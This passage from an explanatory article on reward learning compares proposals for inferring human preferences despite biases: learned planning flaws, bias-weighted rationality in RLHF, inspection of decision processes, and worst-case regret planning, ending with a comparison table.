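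Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that learning reward functions this way cannot work without further assumptions, and it did not work in practice. Shah told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI research, that a system acting on the learned reward functions earned about zero reward on average, which is what it would have earned with random ones.

The researchers therefore assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. Shah acknowledged that it is hard to say precisely what "the same way" means, because a single rule can contain separate instructions for every task. In practice, they used one network for all the tasks and relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules. They also needed one of two further assumptions:

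- The person is close to rational. The researchers first trained the network to plan perfectly, and then let it change to fit the person's behaviour.
- The true rewards are known for some of the tasks. The network learned the person's biases from those tasks, and the researchers then kept it fixed while inferring the rewards in the others.

Learning the biases could give better reward functions than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network was a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and the loss in accuracy outweighed the gain from learning the biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues concluded that systems would need a compromise between learning from data and using what researchers already know about human biases.

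Better networks might reduce the loss in accuracy, but somebody would still have to supply the known rewards. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets double the chance of winning and should be worth twice as much as one. That holds only if people value a chance of winning in proportion to its probability, and many people's answers to the Allais paradox suggest they do not.

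### Trusting some labels less than others

A simpler approach keeps the Boltzmann model but lowers β for answers that seem biased. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a language model estimates the probability D that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The system then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and a choice with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02.

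This can reverse what a reward model learns from a biased majority. When two answers have equal scores, each label changes the scores in proportion to its β. One unbiased label therefore outweighs three biased ones if its β is more than three times theirs.

The researchers tested this with questions designed to trigger known biases. One is the Linda problem, which describes a politically active philosophy graduate and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They simulated raters who favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on these raters' labels, a chatbot gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Training with a fixed β lowered this to 1.8 per cent, while training with a varying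 β raised it to 67.6 per cent.

The gains depended on how accurately the language model judging the answers could identify each kind of bias. For the 21 kinds it identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the improvement over a fixed β was more than 80 percentage points. For the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55 per cent, the improvement was at most 1 point. The researchers also used questions with known answers to set k and θ, and to correct the model's judgments where it tended to get a bias backwards.

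These questions have answers that do not depend on taste. But if a rater prefers a warm answer to a blunt one, calling that a bias is a normative assumption. A language model used as a judge may also share people's blind spots. The paper acknowledges the risk of paternalism and says it overrides people only where long-running psychological research has found their choices to be less rational. That limit is reasonable, but it excludes many of the preferences that matter in training a chatbot.

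### Looking inside the decision process

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what people do, and two people can do the same things for different reasons. Armstrong has therefore proposed looking at how people reach their decisions. People often imagine a situation and judge something in it to be good or bad, and he suggests treating these judgements as the raw material of their preferences. For example, someone running for a train may imagine missing it and judge that to be bad. If she then misses it, her thoughts show that she failed to get what she wanted, although her behaviour would fit equally well with her being fully rational and wanting to miss it.

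Armstrong acknowledges that this relies on the normative assumption that such judgements correspond to what the person prefers. A critic replied that it also requires decisions about which judgements count. If someone imagines that their sister would find a surprise party awful, that judgement is part of their model of the sister, not their own view of parties. Reflexes raise a similar question. Armstrong doesn't count them as values, but he does count people's attitudes towards their own reflexes.

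The practical obstacles are large. The critic expected most neuroscientists to say they could not identify such judgements in the brain within ten years, and Armstrong conceded that using neuroscience this way was still mostly speculative. In the meantime, he hoped the definition would help developers recognise when people's statements are unreliable. The critic still considered this the most promising approach to learning people's values.

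### Planning for the worst remaining reward

A system may not need to know exactly what someone wants if it can act acceptably under every reward function that fits the data. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most methods arbitrarily pick one of these reward functions and treat it as true. They propose that the system instead calculate the greatest loss each possible action could incur under any of these functions, and choose the action whose greatest loss is smallest.

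In one example, a simulated person, Alice, values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The system has to estimate how much more she values one route past these objects than another, and the true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the reward functions that remain possible give differences anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A system that picked one of the remaining reward functions arbitrarily could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

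The method also shows how little the system has learned. The range includes negative numbers, so the feedback doesn't even establish which route Alice prefers. A developer who sees this can collect more feedback before relying on the system.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is among those that remain, which depends on the human model. Lazzati and Metelli allow fairly weak models, such as one that assumes a person's total reward is within t of the maximum. A larger t makes the true reward function more likely to remain, but it also leaves more candidates, which weakens the guarantee. With no human model, every reward function and its negative remain, and the half-maximal regret bound applies. The method therefore lets developers see how much a weaker assumption weakens the guarantee, but it still requires some assumption about the person.

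### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Added data | Remaining assumption | Can developers test the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response times | How long each choice takes | Faster choices reflect stronger preferences, after allowing for reading time and caution | Partly, by measuring times when the difference between the options is known |
| Combined feedback | Several kinds of feedback from the same person | The different kinds do not share an error | Partly, because disagreement reveals errors but agreement does not rule them out |
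| Learned flaws | Behaviour in many tasks, sometimes with known rewards | Flaws stay the same across tasks, and people are nearly rational or the known rewards are right | Only where there is independent evidence of the rewards |
| A separate β for each label | A language model's estimate of bias | The language model is right about what counts as a bias | Yes for questions with a correct answer, but not for matters of taste |
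| Looking inside the decision process | Evidence of how people imagine and judge situations | Those judgements correspond to preferences | No, although researchers could test whether they had identified the judgements |
| Planning for the worst case | None | The true reward function is among those that remain | Partly, because the assumption must be false if none remain |
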